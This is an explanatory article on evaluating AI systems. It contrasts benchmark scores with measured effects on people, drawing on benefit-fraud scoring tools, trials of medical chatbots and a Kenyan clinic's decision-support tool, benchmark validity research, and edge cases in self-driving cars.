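# Testing AI systems for their effects on people, and why edge cases are missed

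## What is the difference between how well a system performs and what it does to people?

Engineers usually test an AI system by giving it tasks whose answers they already know and counting how many it gets right. This measures the system's outputs, but not its effects on people once a hospital, school or benefits office starts using it, such as whether patients recover sooner, pupils learn more, or claimants still get their money on time. Measuring those effects requires studying the people and comparing how they fared with how they would have fared without the system.

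A performance test measures a system's outputs against a standard, such as the share of correct answers. An impact evaluation measures how people's outcomes differ because a system is in use, compared with what would have happened without it. The word "evaluation" on its own covers both. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines it as "the practice of measuring AI system performance or impact". The UK government separates the two in its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (July 2025 version), which excludes technical benchmarks and notes that evaluators had so far carried out few impact evaluations of AI.

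### Models, systems and scores

A model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into a name, a question into a paragraph, or a benefit claim into a risk score. A system is everything that developers and their customers put around the model to put it to use, including the screen, the rules for acting on an output, sometimes other models, and often an employee who makes the final decision.

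A system can perform poorly even when each of its models performs well on its own. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* gives the example of the PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell a blind child who is nearby. Its developers combined a state-of-the-art model for locating people in an image with a face-recognition model that had scored above 90% accuracy. The combined system recognised 10% of the people in realistic footage, where they did not always face the camera.

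Developers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual result is an aggregate score, one number that averages the results over all test cases. Benchmarks cost little to run, and anyone can repeat one later on a different model. Schwartz, in *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, criticizes benchmarks for comparing outputs with judgments fixed in advance, on "canned" tasks, and for making minimal use of how real people respond. Edge cases, meaning people or circumstances under-represented in the system's training data or tests, also have little effect on an average.

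### A city that checks benefit claims

Imagine a city that pays its poorer residents a monthly housing benefit and loses some money to false claims. It buys a system that uses a model trained on past claims to give each new claim a risk score, and that holds payment on every claim scoring above a cut-off. A caseworker then reviews the papers and either releases the money or refuses the claim.

The city is invented, but real offices use tools much like this one. Since 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's benefits ministry, has used a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the ministry was testing another model, which helps choose the claims that staff review.

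A performance test of the city's tool would report the share of flags that are right. It might also report the share of false claims that the tool catches, or how much better it does than picking claims at random. For example, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the advances model was around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random selection.

Such figures may be unreliable even as measures of performance. DWP counts a flag as correct when the employee who reviews the request refuses it, so a mistaken refusal would count as a correct flag. This is a problem of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure. The share of correct flags can also fall after a tool's trial ends. In the pilot of an automated UK check on housing benefit, which used no machine learning, 64% of the cases flagged as high risk involved a wrong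 entitlement. Over the next three years of use, the share was between 34% and 37%, according to a 2024 Guardian report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

An impact evaluation of the city's tool would cover other things, all of which depend on more than the quality of the flags.

| Outcome | Who feels it | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Payments delayed | Flagged claimants, and others waiting in the same queue | The number of caseworkers, and how fast claimants can find their papers |
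| Rent missed | Claimants and their landlords | Savings, help from family, the landlord's patience |
| Appeals | Refused claimants, and the staff who hear them | Whether people know how to appeal (a low count may mean few errors or few people able to complain) |
| Fraud stopped | The city and its taxpayers | Whether another check would have caught the same claim |

Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that the advances model, which beats random selection threefold, had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. A tool can be much better than chance and still stop little fraud if there is little left to find or if other controls catch it first.

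Delays can also affect people whom a tool never flags. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration began holding telephone claims for three days to run anti-fraud checks. According to an internal document quoted in papers that Senator Warren's office (2025) published, the checks flagged fewer than 1% of claims, no significant fraud was found among those, and the hold delayed payments. Measuring the accuracy of the flags would have missed most of that harm, even if every flag had been correct, because the checks cleared nearly everyone who waited.

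### With the system and without it

Take one claimant in the invented city. The tool flagged her, the money came nine days late and she missed her rent. Did the tool cause that? It depends on what she would have done that month had the city paid her on time, and she might have missed the rent anyway. If $Y_i$ stands for the outcome of person $i$, the impact of the system on that person is

$$Y_i(\text{with the system}) - Y_i(\text{without the system}).$$

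Nobody observes the same person's outcome both with and without the tool in the same month. If a person's claim went through the tool, more data about that person will not show what would have happened without the tool.

Evaluators therefore estimate an average difference between groups of people. The most reliable method is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who is exposed to the system. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their outcomes can be attributed to the system. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomising who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. In the city, a computer could randomly decide whether the tool screens each new claim. The evaluator would then compare all the screened claims, flagged or not, with all the unscreened ones. Comparing only flagged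 claimants with unflagged ones would not isolate the tool's effect, because the model flags people who already differ from the rest.

DWP mixes randomly chosen requests in with the ones its model flags and sends both to staff. This is a sound way to test whether the model flags the right requests, but it can't measure how being checked affects people, because staff check both groups. DWP also reports that requests the model flagged and staff then approved took a median of one day longer to be paid than requests approved automatically. This is closer to a measure of impact, but a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and the figure leaves out any honest applicant whom staff wrongly refused.

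The meaning of "without the system" also has to be specified, because it can determine whether the system appears to help or harm people. DWP compares its model with two alternatives, doing nothing about fraud and demanding evidence from every applicant before paying. The model spares most honest people some trouble compared with universal checks, but it can only add to their wait compared with no checks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a template for any claim of impact that includes the population, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison condition and the period.

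The same guidelines warn of spillovers, which the city would certainly have. If caseworkers spend their mornings on flagged claims, the unscreened claims in the comparison group may also wait longer, and the tool will look less harmful than it is. Randomising whole offices rather than individual claims would largely solve this, but it would require many offices.

Often a tool is already in use and nobody ran a trial. An evaluator can still estimate its effect if the city holds payment only on claims that score above a cut-off. Claims just above the cut-off are much like claims just below it, so the difference in outcomes between the two groups estimates the effect of having a payment held. This estimate applies to people near the cut-off and may not hold for those with the highest scores. A staggered roll-out also helps, because an evaluator can compare how outcomes changed in districts that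 had the tool and in districts still waiting for it.

Records from before the tool arrived can also stand in for the missing group. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) treats such records as a trial with only a control arm. The method assumes that a person for whom the new system raises no alert will fare much as people did before, that a correct alert leaves a person no worse off, and that an incorrect one leaves them no better off. These assumptions give a range for the impact instead of a single figure, and the range widens as the system raises more alerts. They suit alerts meant to help the person concerned, but a correct fraud flag is meant to stop someone's payments, so the city would have to consider carefully whose outcome it was measuring.

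A plain before-and-after comparison is the weakest of these designs. *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, another UK government guide, points out that many other factors could have changed the "after" figure. For example, Trendall reports that estimated yearly fraud on advances went from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. Crediting the advances model with the whole change would overlook the other controls that DWP introduced, which the ministry says prevented considerably more fraud than the model did.

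### Users and the people they use it on

In the city, the user is the caseworker. The claimant never opens the tool, did not choose it and may not know that it exists. In Trendall's article, Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a British charity, calls people in this position "decision subjects". The wider term "affected people" covers everyone whose life a system changes, including people who never chose to use it, such as the claimant's landlord or a pedestrian whom a driverless car passes.

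Users and decision subjects often want the same thing. A tool with fewer false alarms saves the caseworker time and spares honest claimants a check. But their interests can conflict over where to set the cut-off for flagging a claim. If the city judges its fraud team by the money it recovers, lowering the cut-off improves the team's results, because the team receives more claims and some of them will be fraudulent. The tool would then do well in a satisfaction survey of caseworkers, even though more eligible families would be waiting for their rent money.

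Something similar happened when HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, matched child benefit records against travel data to find claimants who had left the country. The matching involved no learned model. In *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office reports HMRC's estimate of £366 million in gross savings over five years. It found that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated in the first rollout were ineligible claimants, compared with 54% in the pilot. It also concluded that the rollout "did not adequately consider the impact on claimants" and that HMRC suspended payments for more eligible people than it needed to.

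Even careful trials can overlook the people being decided about. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* concentrates on how AI changes the performance of the people who have access to it. Such a trial would establish whether caseworkers clear more claims per day, and it could follow every guideline without measuring whether claimants were paid late. One remedy is to ask the claimants. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people whose Universal Credit claims DWP had reviewed. They describe this as the first empirical study of the scheme, which had been expanding since 2022. Twenty-two interviews cannot establish how common a harm is, but they can reveal harms that nobody had thought to count.

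### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted evaluations into three layers by what the evaluator examines. They wrote about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, but suggested that the scheme might suit other systems too.

The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. Evaluation at this layer can show that a system makes factual errors or performs worse in some languages than in others. In the city, it would show how many of the tool's flags are correct and whether the tool flags some kinds of household more often. It can give early warning of harm, but whether harm follows depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances, which evaluation at this layer does not examine.

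At the human interaction layer, evaluators study people using the system, in experiments or at their ordinary work. They might find that the city's caseworkers stop reading the papers once they see a high score, or that new staff rely on the tool more than experienced staff do. Some of these effects appear only after months of use. Evaluators can learn little from these studies about what happens when a whole country adopts a system.

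The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economy and natural environment around the system. Here an evaluator could learn that landlords in the city had begun to turn away tenants on benefits because the rent now came late, or that eligible people had stopped applying. Effects too small to notice in any one case can become visible at this scale. Systemic effects are also the hardest to attribute to the system, because so much else changes at the same time. Before release, evaluators can rely only on forecasts and the record of comparable technologies.

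The layers are not ranked or sequential, and they do not correspond exactly to the difference between performance and impact. An evaluator who watches caseworkers for a month without a comparison group is working at the human interaction layer but still has no estimate of impact. The flagged claimant is also hard to place in this scheme. Weidinger and colleagues include people "exposed to AI outputs" in the human interaction layer, but an evaluator who studied only the caseworkers and then the housing market could miss her.

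Most of the safety evaluations of generative AI that Weidinger and colleagues had found by October 2023 were at the capability layer. Newer evaluations measure a wider range of things, but some remain at that layer. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) scores the behaviour of models in 48,540 simulated conversations on 809 metrics. It found that the models' aggregate ranking could reverse on particular benchmarks, which is a good reason to distrust a single score for human impact. Its developers say that it does not directly measure what happens to users. Weidinger and colleagues hold that evaluation at the human interaction layer always needs human participants, so by their standard *ImpactBench* is a performance test.

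## Does a high test score predict good results for the people who use the system?

Performance tests cost far less than impact evaluations, so developers and buyers would save a lot of money if good test scores reliably predicted good evaluation results. Medicine is a useful field for checking this because researchers have run both kinds of study on the same models. Large language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, now get almost perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and many people already ask chatbots about their symptoms.

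### Chatbots alone and chatbots with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of what happens when ordinary people ask LLMs for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that could arise at home, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden and very severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, gave each one or two scenarios, and asked them to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.

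The study randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

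The participants were paid £2.25 to play a part and were not ill themselves. Someone in real pain might question a chatbot more persistently or cope with it less well. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results could differ for rare ones. All three models date from 2024, the researchers collected their data between August and October of that year, and developers have since released several generations of successors. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether real users would do any better with them.

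### Where the answers got lost

The transcripts of the conversations show how a success rate above 90% fell to one below 35%.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Participants who named one in their final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

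The first drop happened when people consulted the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned further symptoms later. Several people asked mainly yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

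The second drop happened when participants used the models' replies to choose their answers. The models mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Small changes in wording could also change the advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

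Doctors learn to ask for facts that patients don't know are important. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested whether newer models do this. In July 2026 they sent four scripted complaints to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each script opened with a vague message, such as a misspelled one about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and revealed the worrying facts later. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model offered home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medication in its first reply to that patient.

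When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask questions before advising, the early home-care advice disappeared from all 12 first replies, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. The models handled explicit dangers better, correcting a patient's stated risky plan 8 out of 9 times without the instruction. The demonstration used four cases, with one run of each and no human patients. It suggests that the first of the two drops still occurs, but it can't show how often people come to harm.

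### Whether a cheaper test would have given warning

Bean and colleagues checked two cheaper tests against their results with people. The first was MedQA, a popular benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. They scored each model on the 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. For each model and scenario, they could then compare the exam score with how well people had done.

The exam scores were, unsurprisingly, nearly always higher than people's results. More seriously, the two were largely uncorrelated. In some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam but fewer than 20% of its users got the right answer. A developer could have allowed for the difference if people had done 40 points worse than the exam score in every scenario, but a higher exam score didn't help predict which scenarios users would get wrong.

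The second test replaced the participants with simulated users, language models that each played a patient and consulted the chatbot. The simulated users did better than real people. Their results only weakly predicted people's choice of action and had no relationship to how well people named conditions.

### What a benchmark measures

The exam questions may well measure medical knowledge accurately, but the ability to help a patient is a different thing. Treating the score as evidence of that ability is a problem of construct validity, as with DWP's fraud flags.

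A licensing exam is also a weaker test of a model than of a person, because a model can pass without abilities that examiners can take for granted in human candidates. A person who passes can almost certainly hold a conversation and notice when an answer makes no sense, and medical schools separately teach students how to interview patients.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides benchmarking into four steps. A benchmark's makers choose a phenomenon to measure, turn it into a task, score the task with a metric, and make a claim based on the score. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to answer primary-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Validity can fail at each step. For example, exams that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's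 score on those problems may not predict how it does with larger numbers.

Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others could not easily tell a real difference from noise. Just over half (53.4%) came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgment, and two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. The figures also describe how researchers build benchmarks, and a benchmark with no published evidence of validity might still predict outcomes well.

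Researchers can look for such evidence by comparing benchmarks with each other. Benchmarks that measure the same ability should agree closely, which psychologists call convergent validity, and should agree less with benchmarks that measure other abilities, which they call discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models.

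Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly on how to rank models. Capability benchmarks labelled "reasoning" often agreed with those labelled "knowledge" about as closely as with each other. The clearest case was BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Its accuracy rankings were closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks, so a model might score higher by reasoning better without becoming less biased. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

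Weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that any one of them is faulty, since "bias" may cover several separate things that each deserve a test. Even if two exams rank models identically, neither may predict whether a patient goes to hospital in time. Finding that out requires comparing scores with what happens to people, as in the trial with the ten scenarios.

### A failure rate that moved with the format

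A test can also make a system look worse than it is. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that in 51.6% of emergencies the system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

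The test of ChatGPT Health used 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and another that added findings such as laboratory results. Each version was run 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the urgency range, getting 93.0% of semi-urgent cases right. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it sent 64.8% to a doctor.

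The 51.6% figure for emergencies comes from 64 responses to four versions of just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Of the 33 responses that were not urgent enough, 28 concerned the asthma attack. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health underestimated none of them in 128 responses. The 51.6% therefore mostly reflects one illness and is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

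In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection, which was that the prompts had the form of an exam. The system had to choose one of four letters, rely only on the information in the message, and answer without asking questions. In a first experiment, they wrote their own asthma case and changed only the answer format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models chose emergency care every time in either format. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that natural conversation rescued the models' performance.

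A second experiment, with the original 60 cases and six models, did not support that general conclusion, and the critics withdrew it.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers within the accepted range, all 60 cases | Emergencies underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full exam instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
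| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models looked better on emergencies in the exam format than in free text. This seems to be largely because of how the researchers scored the free-text answers. Faced with possible ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar at once, to get medical care that day, and to go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't check it. No letter on the scale matched this advice, but the two language models acting as judges had to choose one, and they often chose the letter for "within 24 to 48 hours". More than a third of the free-text answers also asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

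Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a strong case against treating 51.6% as a stable rate of failure, but they do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The product was unavailable in their region, so they tested models from several companies directly, and they acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. The asthma case without test results also remained a problem in every format of the second experiment, and most answers recommended less than emergency care. However, the doctor who audited the answers disagreed with the original labeling of that case as an emergency, so part of the dispute is between clinicians.

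Another of the original findings did not depend on the four letters. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line's number. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The critics never ran the product, so their results neither support nor contradict this finding.

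Rates also differ between models and sets of cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) reports that, in 50 responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated 8% of high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. This study and those on both sides of the ChatGPT Health dispute tested the performance of AI systems. None observed a patient deciding whether to go to hospital.

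### Better decisions and the same recovery rate

Researchers studied an AI tool in real patient visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Penda built the tool, called AI Consult, which checks an officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision. The tool ran on GPT-4o, one of the three models in the British trial.

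*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who did not, 39,849 in all. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where officers had the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. All the officers with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI employees carried out the study, so an independent check was especially valuable.

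The way Penda introduced the tool seems to have mattered, though it would not have changed GPT-4o's benchmark score. An earlier version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The later version ran automatically. In early tests it produced so many red warnings about incomplete notes that the developers expected officers to start ignoring them, so they made it less sensitive. The gains grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use it.

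A mostly different team, including three people from the first study, then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and followed 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

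Experts reviewed 2,000 of the officers' visits and found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. Several things could explain why patients' results did not clearly improve. About 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, which left little room to improve, and recovery depends on many things besides the visit. The experts also judged care from written notes, which can improve more than the care itself.

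Some of the tool's advice also went unused. Experts rated 91.8% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those visits and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged that the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified in 71.6% of visits. As in the British trial, useful information appeared on the screen but had less effect than it might have had, although here the readers had clinical training.

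Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect differed by patients' age or sex, or by the time of the visit. But the trial had fewer than 200 treatment failures, so it could have missed quite large differences between these groups. Officers who had the tool were less likely to identify people at risk of type 2 diabetes. This may be due to chance, because it was one of many secondary outcomes and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested.

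An average this close to zero can still include people whom the tool helped a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer named Njeri, who credited AI Consult with leading her to notice a sign of a heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. "That child would have just gone home," she said. One case like this barely changes an average over thousands of patients, most of whom had infections. The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. Its paper cites an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

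### What changes with repeated use

A twelve-week trial may also miss how people change as they get used to a tool. In the first Penda study, the share of visits in which officers' notes initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests the officers had learned to avoid some mistakes. People can also learn to ignore warnings, or come to rely on a tool so much that they do worse without it.

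Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose splitting the overall effect at time $t$, written $\tau_t$, into two parts:

$$\tau_t = \delta_t + \Delta_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the effect of getting the tool's help for the first time at $t$, and $\Delta_t$ is the additional effect of having had it for every earlier decision. Suppose a warning system improves outcomes by five points on first use, but staff who have seen hundreds of its warnings have begun to dismiss them, which reduces the gain by four points. The overall effect is one point, and an evaluator who saw only that figure might scrap a good tool when sending fewer warnings would have fixed the problem. A separate comparison, between people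 who have just lost the tool and people who never had it, shows whether using the tool has strengthened or weakened people's own skills.

To estimate all of these effects, a trial needs some people who always have the tool, some who never do, and others who gain or lose it at different times. Many trials instead switch the tool on and off at random from one decision to the next. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the result, because a doctor who saw warnings for the last ten patients may treat the eleventh differently even with the tool switched off.

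### Do three failures explain the gap?

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law, and they attribute the gap between high test scores and disappointing results in use to three recurring failures. In "proxy displacement", evaluators measure something convenient instead of what matters, for example by checking that code passes its tests but not that it is secure. In "temporal collapse", they mistake a short-term result for a lasting one, as when a pupil does well with an AI tool's help and nobody checks what the pupil can do later without it. In "distributional concealment", averages hide poor results for particular groups.

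They would measure a system's usefulness as the change in what a person can do:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

$C$ is a list of measures of ability, such as the quality of someone's decisions or how much they remember. The "before" term can be the person's ability before they first used the system, which shows lasting change, or their unaided ability at the same time, which shows how much the system helps in the moment. A programmer who works faster with an assistant but loses the habit of solving problems alone could show a loss on the first comparison and a gain on the second. The first comparison has the usual weakness of before-and-after designs, which is that something other than the system may have caused the change.

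The three failures are useful as a checklist, but the 28 cases support the explanation less well than a reader might expect from their number. The paper's summary links only 20 of them to one of the failures. The eight left out include a widely used hospital sepsis detection model, which the introduction presents as a leading example because it missed 67% of sepsis cases. Several others are not observed failures. One is an inference from research on memory that AI-written summaries "plausibly" weaken learning, and another is the observation that studies of tutoring software seldom measure whether pupils can apply what they learned in other settings. Although the argument is about generative AI, the cases include heart monitor alarms and a score used in criminal sentencing.

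Proxy displacement is also broad enough to fit almost any disappointing result. It fits the British trial, because an exam score stood in for the ability to help, but it would not have helped anyone find the two points where information was lost. None of the three failures describes a test that exaggerates a system's faults, as free-text scoring may have done in the dispute over ChatGPT Health.

Every system in the collection is there because something went wrong or seemed likely to, which limits what the cases can show about how often high-scoring systems fail. Mondal and Bhardwaj say that the collection demonstrates a systematic gap, but its 28 failures might come from 30 systems with high scores or from 3,000. To estimate the share that fail, researchers would have to choose systems by their benchmark scores before anyone knew how well they worked, then measure results for the users of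 all of them. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as success. AI Consult, for example, would pass if the standard was fewer clinical errors, but would remain unproven if it was fewer patients whose treatment failed.

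## What counts as an edge case, and who decides?

A Kenyan clinical officer noticed an infant's heart defect with AI Consult's help. Many developers would call that infant an edge case. The label matters because teams often leave edge cases until last. But people use the term in several senses, and a situation that is an edge case in one sense can be ordinary in another.

### Four meanings

In ordinary software testing, an edge case is an input at the limit of what a program accepts, or at the boundary between two of its behaviours. If a city's benefit form allows surnames of up to 30 letters, a tester would try one with 30 letters and one with 31. Programmers can list such cases fairly easily because they set the limits themselves.

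People who work on self-driving cars more often use "edge case" to mean a rare or unusual event. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of these cars for about 30 years, objects in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that companies use the term this way to excuse embarrassing incidents. He prefers to define an edge case as anything that a system's training data under-represent or leave out, however common it is elsewhere. His team found that an early image-recognition system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or in construction zones.

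The data can also have gaps between the conditions they cover. Suppose developers train a self-driving car on dry roads and wet roads. An icy road is unlike anything in the data, but a road still damp an hour after rain also differs from the data, though less. The car may treat the damp road as completely dry or completely wet.

The hardest cases to list in advance are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. Any serious set of driving data includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain the same three objects, and the right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

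Koopman also holds that when a self-driving car makes a mistake and none of its equipment is defective, it has by definition met an edge case. This goes too far, because if the mistake itself proves that data were missing, missing data can't explain the mistake. He also acknowledges that extra training on a problem sometimes fails to fix it. The definition is more useful before anything has gone wrong, when a team can check what its data contain. The team should also check what its tests contain, because a car may have trained on many examples of wheelchairs but never encountered one in a test.

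### The heavy tail

Some situations are missing from the data only because they are rare. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by looking at a million Powerball tickets. Those tickets would probably include a $50,000 prize but almost certainly no grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million. Severe crashes, which matter most, are also very rare per mile.

A distribution has a heavy tail when very many rare events together make up a substantial share of the total. Suppose there are 10,000 different hazards, and a car meets each of them once in 10 million miles on average. The rate at which it meets any of them is

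$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000},$$

or one hazard every 1,000 miles. Now suppose that engineers drive the car until something goes wrong, fix the cause and drive on. After 100 fixes, the car still meets an unfixed hazard every 1,010 miles. If the same total had come from only ten hazards, ten fixes would have removed it.

Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make this cycle of driving, failing and fixing unworkable as a way to make the vehicles safe. In 2026 he thinks the industry will probably not solve the problem in the foreseeable future, although this is his expert judgment and not a measurement of the tail.

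### Rare in the data and rare in the world

A dataset of rare events reflects its makers' idea of what is rare. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Waymo, the driverless-car company, searched 6.4 million miles of driving records for unusual situations. Automatic rules picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03%. The rules for "special vehicles" cover only emergency vehicles. The rules for pedestrians cover poor visibility and unexpected or unsafe behaviour, but do not mention mobility aids. A school bus or a wheelchair user could still have entered the dataset under another heading, such as scenes staff picked by hand.

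Xu and colleagues also asked a language model to score how rare the scenes in several datasets were. They told it to consider complexity and risk as well as unusual features, so a common but dangerous scene could have scored as rare.

The reference data can make something common look rare. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, collected a thousand "long-tail" driving scenarios in Germany. They included night driving because about 88% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used older dataset, took place by day, and overtaking at more than 100 km/h because the dataset's top speed is about 60 km/h. Night driving is common on the road, but these choices are sensible for testing models on conditions they have seldom encountered.

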